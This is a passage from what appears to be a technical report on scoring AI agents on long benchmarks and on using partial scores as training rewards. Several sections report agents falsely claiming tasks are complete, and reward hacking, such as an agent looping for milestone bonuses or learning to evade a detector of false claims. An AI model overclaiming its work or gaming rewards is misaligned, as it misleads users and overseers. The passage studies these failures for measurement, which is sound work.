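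The software that runs the agent can log why the run ended and how much budget was left. The agent's claim about whether it succeeded is easiest to record if the agent has to make it in a fixed form. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that write code to control robots, the agent ends a run by calling a function with a written report and a separate success claim. If the software running the agent failed, it is better to repeat the run than to give the agent a 0.

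### Results on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

Li and colleagues ran 17 models on the 46 tasks of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, with a limit of 90 minutes per task. The 782 runs scored as follows.

| Score | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more, counted as a pass | 50 | 6.4% |
| 0.75 up to 0.95 | 90 | 11.5% |
| 0.05 up to 0.75 | 401 | 51.3% |
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |

The two middle rows, which binary scoring would count as failures, contain 62.8% of the runs.

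The pass rate and the mean score rank the models somewhat differently. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what the measures capture, which is finishing tasks for the pass rate and making steady progress for the mean score. Chance probably also contributes, because 14 of the 17 models passed three tasks or fewer, and one more pass could move one of them up several places in the pass-rate ranking.

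The mean score is more informative about these weaker models. Neither Kimi K2.6 nor Grok 4.20 passed any tasks, but Kimi's mean score was 0.25, with five runs between 0.75 and 0.95, while Grok's mean was 0.10.

### Timeouts and false finishes

Li and colleagues also broke down the unresolved runs, those scoring below 0.95, by how they ended. In 79% the agent was still working when time ran out, in 19% it stopped by itself, and in 3% the software failed. The percentages cover 660 runs, but 732 were unresolved, so the breakdown seems to leave some out.

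Most of the runs that timed out were far from complete. Their mean score was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. Since the time limit cut off so many runs, the ranking partly measures how fast the agents work.

The agent stopped by itself in 124 unresolved runs. Li and colleagues call 14 of these false finishes, because the agent had a score of at least 0.75 but hadn't satisfied the hidden checks. Kimi K2.7 Code, for instance, stopped with a score of 0.92 on a task to speed up a database. Li and colleagues conclude that agents overestimate how complete their work is and check it too little.

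That may be true, but half of the 14 come from one task, in which the agent acts as a lawyer on four matters and answers questions over 70 stages. Seven models stopped there with scores between 0.80 and 0.87, each with about 20 minutes left. If an agent can't change its earlier answers, these agents may have had nothing useful left to do. When several models stop at nearly the same score, someone should check the task before blaming the agents.

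The 0.75 cutoff also leaves out some of the worst cases. An agent that claims success after stopping at 0.2 misleads its user more than one that does so at 0.9. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space, found that 65% to 88% of false success reports, depending on the model, came when the agent had made no progress. A scorer should therefore count false finishes at every score and identify them by the agent's claim of success, so that an agent that stops early and admits it is stuck isn't counted.

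Runs on *OSWORLD 2.0* ended differently. The paper labelled the problems in every run by four models. Between 75% and 83% of runs ended too early, which includes runs where the agent hadn't checked its result enough. Running out of time or steps was a substantial problem in only 1% of GPT-5.5's runs, 24% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 32% of MiniMax M3's. The two benchmarks define these categories differently, but their limits probably contribute to the difference too. A 90-minute limit cuts off many agents that would otherwise have stopped by themselves, some of them too early.

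### Completion and partial scores on OSWORLD 2.0

In the original results for *OSWORLD 2.0*, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks and had a mean partial score of 54.8%. Completion rates fell steeply on longer tasks.

| Expected time for a skilled person | Tasks | Completed by GPT-5.5 | Completed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
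| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% |

The last row covers only 17 tasks. An agent that completes 10% of such tasks would still have about a 17% chance of completing none of the 17.

According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, partial scores stay high on the longest tasks, so the gap between partial scores and completion rates widens. But another of its results suggests that partial scores fall too. Averaged over five models, the partial score was below 0.3 on 76% of tasks that take a person more than two hours, compared with 44% of tasks that take less than 30 minutes. The gap therefore grows in relative terms, since completion drops to zero while agents still earn some credit, but it may not grow much in percentage points.

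Newer models do better on both measures. The table combines the original result with figures from Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *OSWORLD 2.0* and from Steel's leaderboard, which notes who ran each test and under what conditions. The last column is calculated from the other two. Completed runs score 1, so

mean score of unfinished runs = (mean partial score − completion rate) / (1 − completion rate)

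| Agent | Completion rate | Mean partial score | Mean score of unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | 0.49 |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 31.4% | 68.3% | 0.54 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 44.3% | 77.7% | 0.60 |

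The best completion rate has more than doubled, but the gap between it and the partial score has hardly changed, from 34 points for Opus 4.8 to 33 points for the higher Opus 5 result. Agents finish more tasks than before and also get further on the ones they don't finish.

Small differences in this table mean little. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at the same effort setting, with completion rates 13 points apart, and doesn't explain why. Anthropic reported the Fable 5.1 result itself and changed some of the tasks and grading. Steel warns that the benchmark's June and August releases also differ in their tasks and grading.

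Some newer results omit the completion rate. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Giving the time per task is good practice, but according to Steel, these are partial scores on a subset of the tasks.

### Which number should be the headline

Publishers of *OSWORLD 2.0* results differ on whether to put the completion rate or the partial score first. Epoch AI charts the completion rate and keeps the partial score in its downloadable data. Steel ranks agents by partial score because that score separates agents better, and gives the completion rate in a note where one is available. Yutori, a company with its own agent in the ranking, lists only partial scores in its *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

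Steel's reason is a good one for weak agents, as the results for Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 show. Li and colleagues also expect near-misses to reveal improvements before the pass rate rises. Among stronger agents, the partial score can hide a difference that matters to users. Sai's partial score is about three points higher than Muse Spark 1.3's, but its completion rate is 11 points lower.

Readers also mistake a partial score for a success rate. When Simular, which makes Sai, announced the 73% result, Cross (2026) called it a success rate in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* and concluded that an agent could handle roughly three quarters of such tasks without human intervention. Cross then discussed the cost of dealing with the other 27%, but Sai had left something undone or wrong on about 72% of the tasks.

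A partial score is even weaker evidence of whether anyone would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good.

| Model | Partial score on *OSWORLD 2.0* | Completion on *OSWORLD 2.0* | Freelance projects at professional quality |
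|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.1% | Not given | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 6.3% |

All the columns rank the models in the same order, so partial scores may be a reasonable guide to which of these models is better. But the partial scores are four to eight times as high as the share of projects done to a professional standard, partly because the projects are a different kind of work and may be harder. Newer models can still fall short of a professional standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

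Completion therefore seems the better headline number once agents finish more than a handful of tasks. The mean score of unfinished runs is a useful second number because finishing more tasks doesn't in itself raise it, as it does the overall mean. If almost no agent completes any task, the partial score has to come first, but it should be labelled as the share of checkpoints passed.

### Do partial scores predict completion?

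Given more time, a run that has reached a score of 0.8 looks more likely to finish than one that has reached 0.3. The *OSWORLD 2.0* results at different step limits give a rough test of this.

| Step limit | GPT-5.5: completed | GPT-5.5: partial score | Claude Opus 4.7: completed | Claude Opus 4.7: partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 13% | 46.7% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
| 300 | 13% | 49.5% | 13% | 39.8% |
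| 500 | 13% | 49.5% | 13.9% | 49.1% |

At 150 steps, GPT-5.5 had more than twice Opus 4.7's partial score, but this did not predict which of the two would gain more from a higher step limit. With the higher limit, GPT-5.5's completion rate stayed at 13%, while Opus 4.7's tripled.

The difference is probably due to why the runs ended. GPT-5.5 averaged about 95 steps per task and rarely reached the limit, so raising it changed little. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps, and a limit of 150 would have cut off many of its runs. A partial score is usually final if the agent ended the run, but it measures work still in progress if the limit did.

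Two models are too few to show how well partial scores predict completion in general. A better test would be to save the state of each cut-off run, let the agent continue, and check whether runs with higher partial scores finish more often.

Partial scores also don't show how much work is left for a person. Neither benchmark had people finish the agents' incomplete work. To measure this, a scorer could give people the files from unfinished runs, time how long they take to complete the task, and calculate

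share of work saved = 1 − (time to check and finish the agent's work / time to do the task from scratch)

This number can be negative, for example when someone has to find and undo an agent's mistakes before starting again. It also depends on whether the agent told the user what was missing.

### Two runs at 0.87

Suppose an agent has to write a program that converts customer records from 15 old file formats. In two runs, it produces the same program, which works for 13 of the formats. In Run D, the agent reports that 13 formats work and names the two that don't. In Run E, it reports that all 15 work.

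| Scheme | What the scorer counts | Run D | Run E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 13 of 15 formats work | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Test share | 87 of 100 tests pass | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Rubric | Criteria worth 87 of 100 points are met | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The scores are the same because all three schemes grade the program, and the programs are identical. Both runs also get 0 under binary completion. A rubric could include a criterion about the agent's message. Without one, the message can only affect the score by influencing the judge, probably in favour of the more confident Run E.

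The difference could be large for the user. Suppose writing the converter from scratch takes two hours and fixing the two formats takes 20 minutes. If the user can rely on the agent's report, Run D saves 83% of the work. With Run E, a careful user who spends 40 minutes testing every format before fixing the two saves 50%. A user who believes Run E's report saves more time at first, but could lose or corrupt customer records later.

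False claims like Run E's are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. Agents that explicitly signal completion falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failed runs. Across the study's two benchmarks, rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%. Rates were higher on easier tasks, because agents claimed completion after very little exploration.

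Model developers have also begun to check for this behaviour. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's reports on new models include measurements of false completion claims, and OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

### Scoring the claim separately

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends scoring the task and the report separately. The same work should get the same task credit however it is reported, so differences between reports can affect only the reporting score. Each claim in the report should be checked against the records of the run.

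The reporting score has to penalise errors in both directions. Suppose that in Run F the agent produces the same program again but reports that the conversion failed. It hasn't claimed any success it didn't achieve, but the user might throw away 13 working formats. Two shares can capture both kinds of error:

gaps disclosed = missing results that the agent reported as missing / all missing results

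progress acknowledged = finished results that the agent reported as finished / all finished results

| | Task score | Gaps disclosed | Progress acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run D: names the two missing formats | 0.87 | 2 of 2 | 13 of 13 |
| Run E: reports that all 15 work | 0.87 | 0 of 2 | 13 of 13 |
| Run F: reports that the conversion failed | 0.87 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 13 |

A single accuracy figure would work badly here. Run E's report is right about 13 of the 15 formats, so it would score 0.87 for accuracy, even though the two it gets wrong are the ones the user needed to know about. Regression tests dilute a test share in the same way.

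*CodeActionBench* applies a simpler version of this idea to whole runs. It counts an overclaim when the agent reports success on a failed attempt, and an underclaim when it reports failure on a successful one. A system using OpenAI's Astra correctly reported failure in 70.0% of its failed attempts, compared with 36.8% and 29.3% for two systems using Claude Opus models. Some of the remaining failed attempts were not overclaims, because they ended before the agent could make a claim. A scorer should list such runs separately, since nobody knows what the agent would have claimed.

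When an agent claims success but scores 0, its claim may still be true if the grader wrongly rejected its work. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs the grader again before it counts a claim as false, and marks the claim as unconfirmed if the grader can't be rerun. Repeating the same check would catch a random failure, but not a rule that always rejects a valid answer. The system also judges how serious each confirmed false claim is and whether the claim alone should fail the task.

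Failing the task for a false claim makes sense if someone will act on the claim without checking it. In a results table, though, this would hide how much of the work the agent did, so it seems better to score the work and the report separately. Using the report score in training is riskier. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* warns that agents may learn to evade an imperfect detector of false claims, and notes that nobody has yet tested whether such feedback makes reports more faithful without reducing progress on the task.

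### An example of a results table

The invented results below are for two agents that each attempted the same 100 tasks once, with a limit of 90 minutes. Agent P has the higher partial score, but Agent Q completes more tasks. Most of Agent Q's unfinished runs timed out, so a longer limit might help it. Agent P usually stops by itself with plenty of time left, and in 45 runs it claimed to have completed a task that it hadn't. Its developers should probably get it to check its results before it stops. The last three rows cover only the unfinished runs that the agent ended itself, because the others ended before the agent could make a claim.

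| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 18 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Mean partial score, all runs | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Mean score of unfinished runs | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Unfinished, out of time | 20 runs, mean score 0.48 | 58 runs, mean score 0.42 |
| Unfinished, agent stopped | 60 runs, mean score 0.54 | 15 runs, mean score 0.40 |
| Unfinished, software failed twice | 2 runs, mean score 0.10 | 3 runs, mean score 0.10 |
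| Median time left when the agent stopped | 35 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Agent claimed the task was complete | 45 of 60 runs | 3 of 15 runs |
| Gaps disclosed | 22% | 81% |
| Progress acknowledged | 98% | 95% |

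## Using a partial score as a training reward

A training algorithm usually needs a single reward for each run. Using a partial score as that reward separates unfinished runs that binary completion would all score 0. In controlled experiments on short programs, models trained on the plain fraction of tests passed learned faster at first than models trained on binary completion, but ended up no better.

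### How training compares runs

Many recent projects train agents with GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. For each run in a group of attempts at the same task, GRPO calculates

advantage = (the run's reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes what the model wrote in a run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An advantage further from 0 has a larger effect. All the steps in a run share one advantage, so GRPO also makes the good steps in a poor run less likely. Rewards for single steps are meant to solve this problem.

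If every run in a group fails under binary completion, every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are 0, and the policy learns nothing from the group. The same happens if every run passes. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, give the chance of such a silent group, when each of G runs passes with probability q, as

q^G + (1 − q)^G

| Chance that a run passes | Silent groups, with 8 runs per group |
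|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 92% |

Partial credit seems the obvious way to distinguish between runs that all fail, since they rarely fail to exactly the same degree. In *SETA*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on command-line tasks and rewarded them with the share of tests they passed, plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing every test. This raised the share of tasks with useful reward differences between runs to 86%, from 49% with binary rewards.

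There are other ways to deal with groups whose runs all get the same reward and so provide no training signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces them with new groups, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). If 5% of runs pass and each group has eight runs, this takes about three times as many runs, and it can't help with a task that no run ever completes. A developer can also make the tasks easier. When Shen and colleagues had a model simplify 505 tasks, the median share of tests passed by the small model they were training rose from 6% to 38%.

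### A group that teaches the wrong lesson

Suppose a group of four programs for the earlier problem about products of numbers in a grid includes the slow one, which passed 84% of the tests, and the nearly right one. The pass rates for every program except the slow one are invented for this example.

| Program | Test share | Advantage with binary reward | Advantage with test share |
|---|---|---|---|
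| Slow method, can't handle large grids | 0.84 | 0 | 1.65 |
| Good method, one logical error | 0.30 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Wrong method | 0.30 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Misreads the task | 0.10 | 0 | −1.04 |

The mean is 0.385 and the standard deviation about 0.275. With the test share as the reward, GRPO strongly reinforces the slow program and discourages the one that needs only a small repair. The binary reward provides no training signal here, but it does no harm.

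The slow program may keep a positive advantage even after the policy finds a correct solution. If a correct program replaces the wrong-method one, the correct program gets an advantage of 1.19 under the test-share reward and the slow program gets 0.75. Under the binary reward, the correct program gets 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so the policy moves away from the slow method.

Rescaling the test share doesn't solve this, because any reward that depends only on the test share and rises with it gives the slow program the highest reward. *RefineRL* (2026), for example, squares the share of tests that a program passes before its first failure, so that later tests count for more. If the shares in the table were measured this way, squaring them would raise the slow program's advantage from 1.65 to 1.72.

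Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a trivial difference into a strong push. If three programs pass 50 out of 100 tests and a fourth passes 51, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had solved the problem and the others had scored 0. Another common method, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), avoids this because it subtracts the mean reward of the other runs but doesn't divide. In the table's example, its advantages are 0.61, −0.11, −0.11 and −0.38, so the pushes are weaker but in the same directions.

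### The controlled comparison of May 2026

The grid problem comes from a study in which Li and colleagues compared the two rewards while keeping everything else the same. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems and tested them on 403 others. Each run had 768 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 64 problems. They used GRPO with all three models and also RLOO with one.

The table shows the share of test problems that the trained models solved at the first attempt and within 16 attempts.

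| Model and method | First attempt: binary | First attempt: test share | Within 16: binary | Within 16: test share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

In the main experiment, which used GRPO and the DeepSeek model, the test-share reward was clearly ahead early in training, but its lead had almost disappeared by the end. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnified partial credit while complete solutions were still rare.

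Models trained with the binary reward solved more problems within 16 attempts in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Rewarding the share of tests passed might narrow the range of solutions a model tries, but the evidence is weak. In the main experiment, the two models' results differed on only 23 of the 403 test problems, with 15 solved only by the binary-trained model and eight only by the other.

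The results on the training problems are more informative. After training, both models could solve 2,650 of the 3,521 problems, neither could solve 774, and only one of the two could solve each of the remaining 97. Partial credit should have helped most on the 774, because a binary reward gives no signal until an attempt succeeds.

If the test share helps only early in training, one option is to start with it and then switch to binary rewards. Li and colleagues tried this, using the test share for the first 256 updates and binary rewards for the other 512. The model solved 40.6% of the test problems at the first attempt and 57.8% within 16 attempts, almost the same as with binary rewards throughout. Someone limited to a short training run might still prefer the test share for its faster start.

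### Which way the updates pointed

The problem wasn't a shortage of partial credit. Among groups in which rewards differed at all, 77.5% contained at least three different test shares. Li and colleagues therefore asked whether the updates moved the model towards correct programs. Their test, a gradient probe, works as follows:

1. Take a model from early in training and a problem on which all 16 of its attempts failed.
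2. Get a correct program for that problem from a stronger model.
3. Apply one small update based on the 16 failed attempts and their test shares.
4. Measure how much more likely the model has become to write the correct program.

The measure in the last step is

change = log(probability after the update) − log(probability before the update)

Across 392 problems, the changes clustered around zero. Adding a reworded copy of the correct program to the group made the model noticeably more likely to write the original, whichever reward was used. This expected result confirms that the probe can detect progress.

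They then repeated the probe with one failed attempt at a time. In many groups, some attempts made the correct program more likely and others less likely, so their effects largely cancelled out.

Misleading test scores help to explain this. On 36.5% of the problems that had both kinds of program, the best program with an unproductive method passed a larger share of the tests than the best nearly right one. To see how this affects training, Li and colleagues also counted how often a group gave a positive advantage to an unproductive program and a negative one to a nearly right program, which pushes the policy in conflicting directions. This happened on 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%).

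The 57.4% is less reliable than the 36.5% because it depends more on how the judge classifies failed programs. Changing the judge's instructions or using GPT-5.4 as the judge lowered it to between 21.5% and 41.9%. The probe measures progress towards only one particular correct program, so an update that moved the model towards a different correct solution could look useless. Still, the probe and the final scores support the same conclusion.

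### Where partial credit did help

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report clear gains from VeRPO, a more elaborate form of partial credit. They agree that the plain share of tests passed is a poor reward, and blame the large number of easy tests. On 53% of their training problems, more than 90% of the tests were so easy that the untrained model already passed each one over 80% of the time. An attempt can therefore score above its group's mean by passing a few more easy tests, without progress on the hard ones.

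VeRPO weights each test by

weight = e^(−2p) / (number of tests with a similar p)

where p is the share of the policy's current attempts that pass the test. The top of the fraction favours hard tests, and the division stops a large set of easy tests from outweighing a small set of hard ones. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a problem has 100 tests that 95% of attempts pass and 10 that only 20% pass.

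| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tests passed | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Hard tests passed | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Plain test share | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Reward with difficulty weights only | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| Reward with VeRPO's weights | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Giving hard tests more weight isn't enough here, because Program A's easy tests still win by sheer number. With the division, Program B wins.

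VeRPO also keeps a binary reward throughout training. It adds an advantage calculated from the weighted tests to one calculated from complete success. In the main experiments, the model could try each problem up to four times and received the test results after each try. VeRPO reduces the binary reward slightly for each extra try and calculates the weighted reward separately for every try.

The table shows the share of problems solved by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, after training with different rewards.

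| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Plain test share | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| Difficulty weights only | 30.3% | 35.2% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests alone | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| VeRPO's binary part alone | 30.6% | 34.7% |
| VeRPO in full | 33.1% | 40.4% |

Rewarding the plain share of tests passed did worse than the binary reward on both benchmarks, much as in the May study. VeRPO did best, beating standard GRPO by 8.8 points on Codeforces, a set of contest problems. But about three of those points came from VeRPO's binary part, which gives no partial credit, perhaps because it favours solutions that take fewer tries. The weighted tests added the remaining 5.8 points.

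The Codeforces result was also VeRPO's best. VeRPO's average gain across six benchmarks was 3.12 points with up to four tries, but only 1.26 points when the model was trained and tested with a single try. The single-try experiment is the closest to the May study, so the two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest.

| | May 2026 study | VeRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Test weights | Equal, or fixed before training | Recalculated from current attempts |
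| Many easy tests | Count in full in the plain share | Shrink to the weight of a few |
| Reward for complete success | The top of the scale, or a switch to binary later | A separate binary reward throughout |
| Divides by standard deviation | With GRPO but not RLOO | No |
| Tries per attempt | One | One, or up to four with feedback |

The weights and the separate binary reward look like more important reasons for the different results than the division. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, removing either the weights or the binary reward lowered the results on all five benchmarks, while VeRPO still reached 38.1% on Codeforces with the division put back in. RLOO also omits the division, but the test share brought no gain there. Feedback between tries probably helps too, because a program that passes a few more hard tests can be a useful starting point for the next try.

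VeRPO's weights can't show whether a program uses a good method, though. The program with the logical error might fail hard and easy tests alike, and it would then still get a lower reward than the slow program. Nobody seems to have run VeRPO in the May study's set-up, which would be the best way to find out how much of the gain comes from the reward.

A badly chosen scale can make the problem of easy credit worse. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives a program 0.6 out of 1 for correctness if it runs and prints anything, and only the last 0.4 depends on the tests. A policy could earn most of that reward by printing a constant. In a pilot with 20 test problems, the best trained model passed at least one test on only one of them. The pilot didn't include a model trained with a binary reward, so it can't show whether partial credit helped.

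### From short programs to long agent tasks

Neither main study tested agents working in a real project. Li and colleagues call agent work an open question. Wang and colleagues note that their models write a whole new program at each try, whereas a coding agent plans, uses tools and edits existing files.

Partial credit might well be more useful on long tasks. Complete successes are rarer there, so under binary rewards there are more groups in which every attempt scores zero, and these give no training signal. The share of tests passed may also be a better measure of how much work is left. On a contest problem, one wrong choice of method can make complete success impossible, however many tests pass. But a software request often consists of separate requirements, and an agent that has met most of them can usually keep that work and add the rest.

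Mehta and colleagues at the training-data company Surge AI found signs of this in 83 failed runs by a coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code. The median failed run passed 86% of its target tests, and 84% of the runs broke no regression test. In one run, the agent met nearly all of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place. It failed 16 of 137 target tests because of that mistake, so the 0.88 share of tests it passed was a fair sign that the work was nearly done.

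They then trained the model on 1,700 tasks. The reward was the share of target tests or other required checks that the agent passed, or 0 if it broke any regression test. The trained model did better on all six benchmarks they tried. For instance, it rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from one to five of the 20 projects in *SWE-Marathon*. It also took fewer steps on both benchmarks where they counted steps.

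Shen and colleagues also report gains. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Qwen3-8B improved from 3.1% to 10.7%. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 40% to 43%, which is within the margin of error. Their test rules reduce the usual dilution by requiring that an agent that does nothing fail every test, and that every test check something the instruction asks for.

These results show that agents can improve with partial credit as the reward, but neither project trained the same model on the same tasks with a binary reward. The gains could therefore be due to the tasks, and a binary reward might have done as well. In the May study, the model rewarded for the share of tests passed would also have looked like a success without a binary-reward model to compare it with.

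A gate like the one Mehta and colleagues used can also create silent groups again, because if every run in a group breaks something, they all score 0. This should be uncommon if 84% of failed runs break nothing, but a weaker model or a larger test suite could make it a problem.

Until someone makes the comparison on agent tasks, it seems sensible to keep a reward for complete success alongside any partial credit, and to judge the training by how many new tasks the agent completes. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, advises making rewards only as fine-grained as trustworthy feedback allows. By that standard, one test for each stated requirement is a better basis for partial credit than hundreds of overlapping tests. It would be worth making the same comparison for rubric rewards, because their criteria can also rank runs wrongly.

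### Runs that hit a limit

On long tasks, some runs reach a limit on time, steps or text before the agent finishes. Suppose three runs in a group end before the limit with scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and a fourth is cut off at the limit with files that would score 0.9. The fourth run's advantage depends on how the developer treats runs that are cut off.

| Treatment of the cut-off run | Its reward | Its advantage | What the policy learns about stopping |
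|---|---|---|---|
| Score it 0 | 0 | −1.10 | Avoid long runs, even productive ones |
| Leave it out | None | None | Nothing from this run |
| Give half credit | 0.45 | 0.18 | Good work counts, but stopping in time pays more |
| Give full credit for the work done | 0.9 | 1.24 | There is no need to stop in time |

DAPO leaves cut-off answers out of training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains, scoring them 0 would penalise text that was fine until the limit cut it short. The guide also describes a softer rule, which subtracts a penalty that grows as an answer nears the limit:

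penalty = λ × (length − safe length) / (maximum length − safe length)

Answers below the safe length incur no penalty. If the safe length is 80,000 tokens, the maximum is 100,000 and λ is 0.5, an answer of 90,000 tokens loses 0.25. This encourages the policy to finish early, but it also penalises correct answers that had to be long.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent trained only with reinforcement learning that solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified at the first attempt. Like DAPO, *DeepSWE* left out runs that hit a limit, and it reports that this made training more stable.

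Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *SWE-Master* when they tried DeepSWE's rule on their own coding agent. Rewards fell steadily and training collapsed. Giving cut-off runs a score of 0 had also failed. Early in training, about 20% of runs hit a limit, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests instead of submitting its work. Song and colleagues tested the code from those runs and found that 24.3% of it already solved the problem, so about one run in 20 overall had succeeded but received no reward.

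To fix this, they submitted the code automatically when a run hit a limit, and gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 1 if it passed every test. Rewards then rose steadily. The agent solved 57.8% of SWE-bench Verified before reinforcement learning and 61.4% after it. The half credit applies only to finished work that the agent failed to submit, so an incomplete solution still earns 0.

Half credit also gives the agent a reason to submit. If its code is right with probability 0.6, submitting earns 0.6 on average, while working until the limit earns at most 0.5. Working until the limit earns more on average only if the extra work more than doubles the chance of being right. To act on this, the agent needs to know how many steps remain, so Song and colleagues had the environment report that number after every turn.

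They think DeepSWE's rule failed for them because their agent had first learned from long example runs and their training problems were harder. Another possible reason is that leaving out cut-off runs does not discourage an agent from repeating the same actions without progress. Leaving them out may do little harm when few runs hit the limit. Mehta and colleagues also left such runs out, and their agent ended up taking fewer steps.

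*Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training research agents, penalises idling, looping and hitting the limit only when a run is unsuccessful, so a long search that finds the answer keeps its reward. However, rewards can't fall below 0, so the penalties have no effect on a failed run that has earned no partial credit.

None of these rules should apply when the software fails. If a container, the isolated environment in which the agent works, crashes or doesn't start, the result doesn't reflect the agent's ability. Song and colleagues leave such runs out, while Mehta and colleagues discard the whole group of runs and replace it.

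A rise in cut-off runs can also have a cause that no reward will fix. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which the agent was supposed to summarise its earlier work when its context filled up, but a configuration error made 98.3% of full summaries fail. Without a record of what it had done, the agent repeated work. The average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs reached the time limit. A length penalty would have penalised the agent for the configuration error, so a developer should read some of the cut-off runs before changing the reward.

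## Paying for progress step by step in training

GRPO gives every step in a run the same advantage, so it reinforces or discourages them all equally. Cui and colleagues collected 9,600 coding runs while training one model, and the average run had 47 steps. A failed run of that length might include the search that located the bug, an edit that fixed half of it, and thirty steps of rereading the same file. A single final score doesn't show which of these steps to encourage.

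This matters most early in training, when nearly every run fails. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled runs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on several long tasks. Nearly all of them (96.5%) failed, and 85.6% of the groups of runs contained no success. Yet human annotators and a model judge found something useful in 72.2% of the steps in failed runs. That figure is generous, because a step could count as useful merely by being a valid command, but it suggests that distinguishing between steps in failed runs is worthwhile.

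An obvious solution is to give the agent a bonus whenever it reaches a milestone.

### Why a bonus per milestone invites repetition

Suppose the agent filing the expense claim earns 0.2 each time it attaches the right receipts. It can remove them and attach them again. After attaching them ten times, it has earned 2.0, twice the score of a perfect claim.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case, from before anyone trained language models this way. An agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners got extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course (DeepMind, 2020). It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks over and over instead of finishing the race.

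Language models can learn the same habit. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a small model to fix software problems in at most 15 steps. Each step could earn up to 0.4 for a correctly formatted, successful call to a suitable tool. The run as a whole earned

- 10 for a patch that passed the tests;
- 0 for a patch that failed them;
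- −1 for submitting without changing anything;
- −2 for never submitting.

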